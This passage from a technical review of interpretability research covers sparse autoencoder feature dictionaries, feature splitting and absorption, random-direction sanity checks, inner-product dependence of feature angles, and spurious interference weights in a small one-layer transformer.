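How specifically a direction represents "December" depends on how many of the yearly waves the network keeps. If it keeps only the first pair, the directions for all the months lie in a plane, and those for January and March add up to 1.73 times the direction for February. So no readout of that plane can distinguish a passage that contains both January and March from one that strongly represents February. Each direction in the plane stands for a time of year, and "December" is a label for one of them. If the network keeps all eleven waves, it can distinguish every combination of months except all twelve from none. The Wikipedia network with 1,000 dimensions is much closer to the second case, since a linear readout recovers the months almost perfectly, although the directions for months in the same season still overlap.

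Whether separating the directions of related words removes noise depends on what one wants to read. If one wants to know whether the word "December" is in the passage, the contribution of "January" is an error, and a reading vector that cancels it is better. That network has enough room to do this with little drawback. Cancelling the contribution of the context would probably leave almost nothing of "Beatles", because the network stores that word mainly through the words that appear with it. Shi and colleagues point out that a method built to find separate directions may count such merging as a failure, even where the merging helps the network reconstruct its input.

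Ivanov and colleagues divide interference in a similar way. They call it incidental if unrelated features share dimensions to save space, and structural if the arrangement reflects how features are related. Their example of structural interference is a triangle for rock, paper and scissors, with heads and tails as an opposite pair at right angles to it. They argue that extracting five separate directions would lose this structure. But the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues learned the same triangle and pair for independent features, so we can't tell from the shape alone which kind of interference produced it. We also have to know which features occur together or what later layers do with them.

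Anyone who has the five directions can recover the structure by calculating the angles between them, but an analyst who keeps only a label and a strength for each direction loses it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* about days, colours, temperatures and ages, which Llama 3.1 8B represents on curved surfaces or lines. Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct these shapes accurately but tend to break them into many fragments, some responding to a narrow range of values and others to a wide one. Moving the activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues expect that pushing the activation along a single fragment would often move it off the curve, which could explain why such edits are unreliable.

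In the line-break task, ten directions in Claude 3.5 Haiku cover all the character counts. One responds to counts between about 35 and 55, and another to counts between about 45 and 65. Both labels are correct, but the model can't determine from either direction alone whether a nine-letter word still fits on the line. It needs the relative strength of the two, and their overlap is part of how the curve encodes the character count.

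## Feature dictionaries of large language models at several distances

Nobody has a list of a large language model's features like the list of words in the Wikipedia autoencoder, so researchers estimate the feature directions from the model's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. The directions they find depend partly on how they estimate them.

### How a sparse autoencoder estimates directions

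Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer and call its hidden units latents. Each latent i has a vector e_i for reading the activations and a direction v_i for rebuilding them:

z_i = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i)

h′ = c + z₁·v₁ + z₂·v₂ + … + z_n·v_n

Here h is the activation vector, z_i is the strength of latent i, b_i and c are learned constants, and n is the number of latents. The dictionary is the list of directions v₁ to v_n. Many papers call the latents "features", but a latent is only an estimate and may not match a property the network represents.

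Training minimises the average of

|h − h′|² + λ·(z₁|v₁| + z₂|v₂| + … + z_n|v_n|)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second, the penalty, rewards using few latents. Without the lengths |v_i|, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Another common design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each input.

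The penalty favours directions that match the network's own. If the activation is the French direction at strength 1, a single latent along that direction incurs a penalty of λ. Two latents at 45 degrees on either side of it could produce the same vector, but each would need a strength of 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41λ.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty can also favor the wrong latents. If "French" and "mentions a dog" always occurred together and their directions were at right angles, the penalty would be 2λ for two separate latents but only 1.41λ for one latent along the sum of the two directions. The method finds directions that describe the activations with a small penalty. These are the network's feature directions only if the features occur in enough different combinations.

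### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known large dictionaries come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

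| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows an example of feature splitting. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the next and to eleven narrower ones in the largest, all with similar directions. The count grew about as fast as the number of live latents, but this is a single example and the pattern may not hold for other features.

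Better evidence supports a rule for which concepts get a latent at all. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if its frequency in the text was above roughly one over the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

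Even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The rest may still be recoverable from combinations of latents, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

The researchers also looked at which latents have directions close to a chosen one. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Those for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Separate groups of latents for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines surround one for immunology. Latents for legal immunity are in the same neighbourhood but well apart from the medical groups.

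The Golden Gate latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include references to similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the model may use weak activation for related ideas, the autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, and overlapping directions may interfere. A list of activating texts does not show which of these apply.

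### Small shapes, clusters and the whole cloud

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for structure at three distance scales in published feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304 dimensions.

At the shortest range, the researchers looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form in word embeddings. They computed the differences between pairs of dictionary directions and grouped similar differences, but found mostly noise.

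The researchers then examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. These parallelograms were also poor at first, largely because of properties unrelated to meaning, mainly word length. Length distorted the shape for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. The shapes became much clearer after the researchers projected the activations onto the dimensions that best separate the known relations. But this projection is fitted to make pairs with the same relation agree, so some of the improvement is built in, and it does not change the negative result of the search among dictionary directions.

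The result was clearer in the middle range. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, Li and colleagues recorded which latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They grouped the latents from this record, without using their directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

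Latents in the same group also tended to have similar directions. The groups matched a separate grouping by cosine similarity 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels would. A linear classifier could predict a latent's group from its direction, scoring 74 standard deviations higher than it did on random directions. These differences are too large to be chance, but they do not measure how strong the relation is, because with thousands of latents even a modest tendency is many standard deviations from zero. Some clustering is expected, since giving overlapping directions to words from the same passages can help a network compress text.

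At the longest range, the directions do not spread evenly over the space. The variance along the i-th widest axis of the cloud they form falls roughly as i^(−0.47) in layer 12 and i^(−0.25) near the first and last layers. By the argument behind the Welch bound, an even spread gives the smallest total of squared overlaps between directions. Over the 100 widest axes, an exponent of −0.47 makes that total about 40% larger than the minimum, while −0.25 makes it less than 10% larger. The crowding is therefore most uneven in the middle of the model.

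Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used the latents' activations on a large collection of texts to identify which latents are special cases of others. They found 114,762 pairs of a general latent and a more specific one in a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Some pairs form chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. A cluster of directions can therefore contain a general feature and its special cases. It can also consist of fragments of one curve, as Bhalla and colleagues found for days and temperatures.

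### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A dictionary's crowding is its number of latents per dimension, which the analyst chooses. The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues range from 512 to 131,072 latents, or from 0.17 to 43 per dimension for the model with 3,072 dimensions.

The Welch bound rises only from 0.009 for 4,096 latents in that space to 0.018 for 131,072, so more latents do not force much more overlap. Large dictionaries contain close directions because the additional latents often represent variants of something the dictionary already contained. The directions in a small dictionary can be far apart, but each has to cover several features. Adding latents allows each direction to be more specific, but similar latents then have directions that lie close together. An analyst can change this trade-off by changing the dictionary's size, without changing anything in the network.

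Splitting is harmless if the dictionary keeps the general latent alongside the specific ones, or if the specific ones together cover the same cases. Absorption is worse because the general latent remains in the dictionary but no longer responds to some of the cases it should cover.

To see why this happens, take a general feature with direction g and a specific one with direction s, where the general feature is present whenever the specific one is. The activation can be written in two ways:

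f_g·g + f_s·s = (f_g − f_s)·g + f_s·(g + s)

If both features have strength 1, the left side needs two active latents. On the right side the first term is zero, so one latent along g + s is enough. Training rewards using fewer active latents, so the specific latent comes to contain part of the general direction, and the general latent is off when both features are present.

Hedging happens when a dictionary is too small to give correlated features separate latents. Suppose a general feature with direction g and a specific feature with direction s share one latent, and the specific feature is present in a fraction q of the cases where the general one is. If the latent is active at strength 1 whenever the general feature is present, the direction that minimizes squared error is g + q·s. The general latent then includes a little of each special case that has no latent of its own.

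Both patterns appear in an experiment by Peng and colleagues with the first letters of words. They used the directions in their largest dictionary as a reference and described the latents of smaller dictionaries as mixtures of those directions. The last four columns give the share of inputs with each prefix that activate the latent.

| Latents in dictionary | Direction of the latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
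|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 a + 0.11 as + 0.08 ab + 0.03 ap + 0.02 ah | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0% | 87% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0% | 0.3% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.79 as + 0.36 a | 3% | 0.3% | 0% | 78% |

The first row looks like hedging. The smallest dictionary has one latent for the prefix "a", and that latent's direction includes small amounts of the directions for more specific prefixes. In the next dictionary, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, and the direction of the "a" latent no longer includes theirs.

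The second row looks like absorption, although Peng and colleagues describe it as splitting. The general latent now misses 76% of the inputs that begin with "ab", because a specific latent activates on them instead. Someone who labelled the general latent "begins with a" after reading its strongest examples would have no reason to suspect that it misses these inputs.

Absorption also changes the angles between latents. The latents for "ab" and "as" each contain 0.36 of the direction for "a". Even if all the reference directions were at right angles to each other, these two latents would have an overlap of 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13, about seven times the typical overlap of two random directions. They would appear as neighbours on a map of the dictionary. The two latents are related, but the amount of overlap comes from how the autoencoder assigned features to its latents.

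Small dictionaries can also merge features that have little in common beyond a word. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found one that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *Metamorphosis* and the robots of the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary has separate latents for several of these. In that dictionary, a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons activates the franchise latent at 0.24 and does not activate the general transformation latent. A definition of an electrical transformer activates the electrical latent at 0.30 and the franchise latent at 0.04. The small dictionary's latent is therefore polysemantic even though the network distinguishes these features.

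### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

Several results suggest that different dictionaries for the same layer often disagree on its directions, though they should agree if the directions were the network's own units. Leask and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis. Bussmann and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues discuss, decomposed the directions of one dictionary into combinations of more basic ones. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the latents matched.

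Part of this instability probably comes from the method. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), some of it arises because a latent's vectors can be rescaled and because its reading vector and direction are trained independently. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) identifies another source of apparent disagreement. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect by switching it off at the token where it is most active, but two dictionaries may pick different tokens. In pairs of dictionaries that Google released for Gemma 2, latents with matching directions were most active on the same token only 30% to 48% of the time. In autoencoders trained for the comparison, most of the disagreement about a latent's effect disappeared when Noël used the same token for all the autoencoders.

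Peng and colleagues argue that there is a definite list of features and that dictionaries recover more of it as they grow. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most k directions from a fixed list, that no small set of these directions nearly cancels, and that the features occur in all combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list is as economical. Any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some activations.

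A second theorem shows that a good dictionary too small to hold the whole list of features will contain the most common ones, rather than new mixtures, if it has the right number of active latents. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequencies of features fall as one over the square of their rank, it covers only on the order of √n features in a dictionary of size n, or a few hundred when n is 131,072. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

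About 70% of the directions in the trained dictionary with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components usually shared about 1% and never more than 15%. Larger dictionaries kept a similar number of broad latents and added specific ones, whereas the clusters from an ordinary clustering method only got smaller.

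The 70% figure does not directly contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because it comes from a small dictionary, which should hold mostly common features, and Peng and colleagues found that common features persist more often. Their criterion is also fairly loose, since it counts two directions as a match at a cosine of 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees. The results come from embedding models, and models that generate text may behave differently.

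The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues observed this for the prefix "a", whose best latent became less accurate as the dictionary grew and then recovered. But they had also allowed more active latents in the larger dictionaries, 128 instead of 32. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the drop in accuracy disappeared. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of what researchers have attributed to dictionary size.

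Curved features are a problem for any fixed list of directions. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku lie along a curve, and larger dictionaries could presumably keep cutting it into shorter pieces with nearly parallel directions, which the assumptions of Peng and colleagues exclude.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose making the level of detail an explicit part of the description instead of looking for one correct level. They borrow the idea from renormalisation, the branch of physics that relates descriptions of the same system at different resolutions. Describing a gas by its pressure ignores individual molecules, and the theory includes conditions for when this is safe. They compare this with a latent for "scientist" that splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary.

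Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two cutoffs. The implicit cutoff is the finest level of distinction the network learned from its data, and the explicit cutoff is the one the analyst imposes through choices such as dictionary size. The explicit cutoff should be no finer than the implicit one, though it may be coarser if the omitted details do not affect the behaviour in question. They regard dictionary size as a setting that influences the result rather than as the right scale itself. They suggest that a natural scale still has to be found, perhaps from the variance of directions in the activations or from the length of text over which a feature stays constant.

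This research agenda does not yet include a way to find the network's cutoff. It would be most useful if general features disappear from detailed dictionaries. If large dictionaries keep both general and specific features, as Peng and colleagues predict, an analyst could use one large dictionary and choose the level of detail afterwards.

### Nearly random directions

A more basic objection is that the usual tests may not show whether a dictionary has found anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, every direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the others, either the directions or the reading vectors were fixed.

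The table gives results for one design with about 160 active latents. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a property such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
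|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading vectors fixed | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the latents also predicted activations almost as well for the soft-frozen version (0.88 accuracy) as for the trained one (0.90).

"Nearly random" needs some qualification. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A soft-frozen latent can therefore have an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature direction, whereas a random latent would typically have 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but a latent can be useful without pointing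 almost exactly along the feature.

This extra room is only part of the explanation. When directions had to keep a cosine of 0.95 with their starting points, they could overlap by only about 0.3 with a feature at right angles to the start. Variance explained fell to 69%, but probing still scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. With completely fixed directions, probing remained high, probably because the reading vectors could still learn to detect the property. Causal editing fell to 0.55, so in this layer the test did distinguish trained from random directions. In a later layer, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

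The trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The gaps were often small, however. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests and do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail. In the six levels of claims, a good probing score shows that a property is accessible (L2) but does not identify the direction the network uses for it (L3).

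Their artificial data, where the true directions are known, support this reading. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they found belonged to the most common features, which agrees with the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet and with the theorem of Peng and colleagues.

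Earlier, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, had randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. Latents from models with random weights were about as interpretable as those from trained models. Since a model with random weights has learned nothing, interpretable latents can come from patterns in the text alone.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues, but later studies have used similar controls, with mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained dictionary with a random one of the same width on biomedical matching tasks. The trained dictionary's mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first, was higher by 0.10 to 0.13, and the random dictionary did worse than the raw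 activations. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), however, a random dictionary detected fine-tuning about as well as a trained one, although the study tried only one random dictionary.

Peng and colleagues measured agreement between dictionaries. Directions that stayed near independent random starting points would not match across separately trained dictionaries. A match in every larger dictionary is therefore evidence that training moved a direction towards something in the data, provided the dictionaries did not start from the same random values. This condition matters because *Aligned Training* reports that another method's apparent stability came from shared starting values.

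### Angles depend on the inner product

All talk of neighbouring features, clusters and the shape of the cloud relies on the cosine between directions. The cosine depends on the inner product, and the usual inner product gives every unit of the layer equal weight. For a layer whose output goes straight into a linear map, this is only a convention. One can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by its inverse, and the network's output stays the same. The inner product of two feature directions changes from w_i·w_j to

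(Dw_i)·(Dw_j) = w_i·(DᵀD)w_j

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) applied such transformations to two small image classifiers. In a network that recognises digits, the cosine between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same. In a network that recognises objects, a stronger transformation, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the inputs.

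A suitable D can remove all overlap when there are no more features than dimensions. For example, the right stretch makes two directions at 60 degrees perpendicular. When features outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound applies for every D, so some overlap remains under every inner product, but the choice of inner product determines which features overlap most.

The choice of inner product affects the three ranges of structure differently. When Li and colleagues removed word length to find their parallelograms, they in effect chose an inner product that gives word length no weight. The uneven shape of the cloud depends entirely on this choice, since rescaling the axes can always make the directions spread equally along all of them. The groups of latents that are active together do not depend on distances. A linear classifier that predicts a latent's group from its direction does not depend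 on them either, apart from details of its training, because it can compensate for any D. The classifier result is therefore the more robust of the two tests of clustering, although the other test, agreement with cosine groups, gives a result further from chance.

The dictionary also depends on the choice of inner product, because the sparse autoencoder's loss measures squared error with the ordinary one. Rescaling the activations before training increases the loss from some errors and reduces it from others, which would generally lead to different latents.

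The ordinary inner product is not completely arbitrary in a language model, because transformers divide the activation vector by its ordinary length before most computations. This largely restricts D to rotations, which preserve angles. Cain tested no transformers and acknowledges that such steps may narrow the choice of inner product. But a model can use the length of the whole vector without using the angle between two features as a measure of their similarity.

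Comparing different networks raises the same problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that standard measures of similarity depend on the overlaps between feature directions as well as on the features. If two networks store the same d features along independent random directions in m dimensions, their measured similarity is about m/d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.004 on a scale where 1 means identical. They also found that two networks with exactly the same features can score lower than two that share only some. Comparing the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of the raw activations restored much of the similarity.

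How strongly a readout responds to a feature does not depend on the choice of inner product. The response is the dot product of a reading vector with the feature's direction, and when D changes the direction, its inverse changes the reading vector so that the result stays the same. The choice of inner product can change how close the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz are, but not whether a later part of the model that reads for the bridge also responds to Alcatraz. Determining whether it responds requires the reading vectors in the model's weights, which the sparse autoencoder does not provide.

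## Spurious connections in a one-layer language model

A model's weights contain its reading vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "virtual weight" for the inner product of a reading vector and the direction in which an earlier part of the model writes a feature. The model doesn't store virtual weights, but multiplying the matrix that writes by the matrix that reads gives all of them at once.

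A virtual weight is the same for every input, so a table of virtual weights would be something like a wiring diagram of the model if both ends of every connection had a clear meaning. But all these connections pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers. The connections therefore have to share dimensions, just as features do.

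### How connections leak into each other

A short note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) works out what sharing does to the weights. Imagine a network with a separate dimension for every feature, in which each feature connects only to those the task requires. These are the ideal weights. Squeezing the features into fewer dimensions mixes the ideal weights together, and the virtual weight from feature i to feature j becomes

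Σ_{k,l} (overlap of i with k) · (ideal weight from k to l) · (overlap of l with j)

The term with k = i and l = j is the ideal weight, and every other term is a spurious contribution from another connection. Suppose the ideal network connects "mentions a dog" to the output word "bark" with a weight of 1, and doesn't connect "French" to any output word. If the directions for "French" and "mentions a dog" overlap by 0.2, French text gets a connection of 0.2 to "bark". It also gets a connection of 0.04 to any output word whose direction overlaps with that of "bark" by 0.2.

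This formula assumes that the ideal weights add up, which Olah and colleagues later came to doubt. In their counterexample, two features share one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1, and the network has to double both. Adding the two ideal weights gives 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features.

### A toy model with known connections

To see such leaks in a trained network, Olah and colleagues treated the small autoencoder as a circuit. The autoencoder should copy each feature to the output, so the ideal weight is 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the network has 10,000 virtual weights. Only 100 of these are real connections, but the other 9,900 cannot all be zero. If the real connections all have strength 1, the argument behind the Welch bound implies that the others have a typical size of at least 0.20.

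The researchers trained two such networks from different random starting points and plotted the virtual weights of one against those of the other. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the other weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The task determines the real connections, but which features overlap depends on the starting point and the training data. Josh Batson had earlier noticed a similar pattern when comparing two one-layer language models.

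Agreement between runs is an imperfect test, because in some settings both runs settle into the same arrangement and their spurious connections agree too. Olah and colleagues stopped training early, which made the results look more like those from language models. With full training, the real connections agreed perfectly between runs, while the spurious ones became more regular but still differed.

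Ignoring the small weights would work in this model, but not in general. To show this, the researchers built a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions. About 200 of the 16,384 possible connections were real, with ideal strengths spread between 0 and 1. After training, many real connections were no larger than the spurious ones.

Interference can be defined as the difference between the observed and the ideal weights, so a connection of 0.7 that should have been 1 contains −0.3 of interference. It can also be defined by removing one connection at a time and measuring how the loss changes. A connection is then an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, so the connection of 0.7 would count as real if removing it raised the loss.

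Both tests take too much computation for a large model. There are 10¹⁴ virtual weights between two layers with ten million features each. Olah and colleagues therefore tried scores that take less computation. One score multiplies each weight by the average strength of its source feature over the inputs on which its target feature is active.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, did better on the harder task by learning a ranking of the connections. At each training step, their method keeps a random number of the top-ranked connections and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss. Keeping only the top-ranked connections gave a lower loss than keeping them all, so the leaks were measurably raising the loss. The researchers could reliably reproduce the original behaviour only by freezing the matrix that compresses the input, which suggests the example is somewhat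 delicate.

### Every connection in a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It omits the normalisation steps that most transformers have, so its virtual weights are exact products of its matrices.

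Unlike tokens, the layer's 1,024 neurons may not have an obvious meaning, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neurons' output from their input, here using 4,096 latents. A correction term supplies whatever the transcoder misses. The model's behaviour then depends on six families of virtual weights, whose sources include tokens and the 1,024 possible positions in a text.

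| Connection | What it determines | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to output | how the current token changes the score of each possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to latent | how the current token activates each latent | 21.0 million |
| Latent to output | how each latent changes the scores | 16.8 million |
| Earlier token, through attention, to output | how the tokens a head attends to change the scores | 83.9 million |
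| Earlier token, through attention, to latent | how the tokens a head attends to activate each latent | 83.9 million |
| Token to token, within attention | how much a head attends from one token to another | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million connections, over 100 times the number of parameters. They cannot vary independently because they all come from the same 2.9 million parameters.

The training text includes paper titles in capitals, one of which contains "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E", although none of its three routes to the output ranks "E" highest. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct route from the current token and its position, "ely" on the attention route, and "ATION" on the route through the neurons. All three routes give "E" a fairly high score, and it has the highest total.

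The token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so any effect this connection has on the model's predictions there makes them worse. The likely cause is the narrow residual stream, since nothing in the data would produce such a weight if training could set each virtual weight separately. Badly chosen features cannot explain the connection, because both ends are tokens.

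### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each connection in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the connection. For a connection of strength w to an output token, it is

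effectiveness = ½ · average of [ s²·w²·p(1 − p) ]

where s is the strength of the source on a given input and p is the probability that the model gives to the target. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the model's loss.

The factor p(1 − p) makes many large weights ineffective. When its source is active at strength 1, a connection of strength 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08. A connection of strength 2 to a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of 0.0002, which is 400 times less. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is also large, but the other routes lower the score of "utions" and so make it improbable. This connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

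Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the connection. For connections to an output token, it has an exact formula:

helpfulness = average of [ ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the target is the next token, otherwise 0) ]

Removing a connection of strength 1 to a token with a probability of 20% lowers the loss by 0.135 when another token comes next and raises it by 0.865 when that token does. The connection therefore helps if the token comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Since "utions" never comes next after "IN", removing a positive connection between them always lowers the loss. The connection is therefore harmful, though only slightly.

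Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second. The other top entries are also plausible endings in capitals.

### Harmful connections of every size

Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness of all 331 million connections on 537 million tokens of text. Calculating helpfulness takes little computation for the three families that lead to the output, but a lot for the other three. A single connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell which effect is larger. To compare all six families, they estimated helpfulness for samples of connections, using a billion tokens.

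Helpful and harmful connections occur at every size of virtual weight. For the connections from "IN" to the output, the median virtual weight is about a third the size of the largest, so size hardly distinguishes the important connections from the rest. Effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and its median is one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

Effectiveness is a better but incomplete guide to whether a connection is helpful. In a sample of 1,111 connections from all six families, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful connection scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. This is to be expected, because training corrects a connection more strongly the more it raises the loss, and leaves many slightly harmful ones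 in place.

The scores have no gap between effective and ineffective connections, so any cutoff is a matter of judgment. The table shows how much removing the least effective connections worsens the model's performance on text that the researchers had not used for scoring.

| Share removed | Connections left | Compared with the original parameters | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 63 times as many | 0.0001 nats |
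| 70% | 99 million | 34 times as many | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 17 times as many | 0.07 nats |

(Turner and colleagues round the last figure to 0.1 in their summary.) For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing every token with equal probability would give 8.32. By this measure, removing 85% of the connections loses about 1.4% of what the model has learned. Removing 99%, which leaves roughly as many connections as the original model has parameters, severely damages the model.

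A better score would probably not help much, because a large share of the connections are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, removing the connection raised the average loss in 47.6% of cases. Many of these effects are too small to distinguish from chance, but the clearly helpful connections alone still make up tens of percent of all connections, or tens of millions.

In the sample, 2.4% of the connections account for 90% of the summed helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the whole model, those percentages would be 8 million and 45 million connections, both more than the original 2.9 million parameters. These estimates come from removing connections one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

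The filtered table of connections also no longer describes a network with 256 dimensions. Each original parameter contributes to many virtual weights, so no edit to the parameters removes only the connection from "IN" to "utions".

### Reading a latent's role from its strongest connections

Researchers often interpret a latent by listing the output tokens it connects to most strongly. Turner and colleagues found cases where this works. One latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its largest negative weights go to pieces of European words. These connections are also among the most effective, so sorting by effectiveness instead of weight hardly changes the list.

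Another latent responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These connections are ineffective or harmful, so the list of largest weights is misleading. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones.

Input weights can be misleading about what a latent tracks even when the large ones are not noise. A third latent responds to line breaks in blocks of program code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position alone cannot activate it. Position also reaches the latent through attention with nearly the opposite effect, and the net input is at most about 30% of the level needed for activation. The direct connection from the line-break token is weak. The more useful connections are the strongest negative ones, which come from other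 whitespace tokens, such as spaces. Attention provides the information that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the latent off at those other tokens.

Scores based on how often two features are active together would miss these negative connections, because they keep the latent inactive. Turner and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the latent's activation without the connection.

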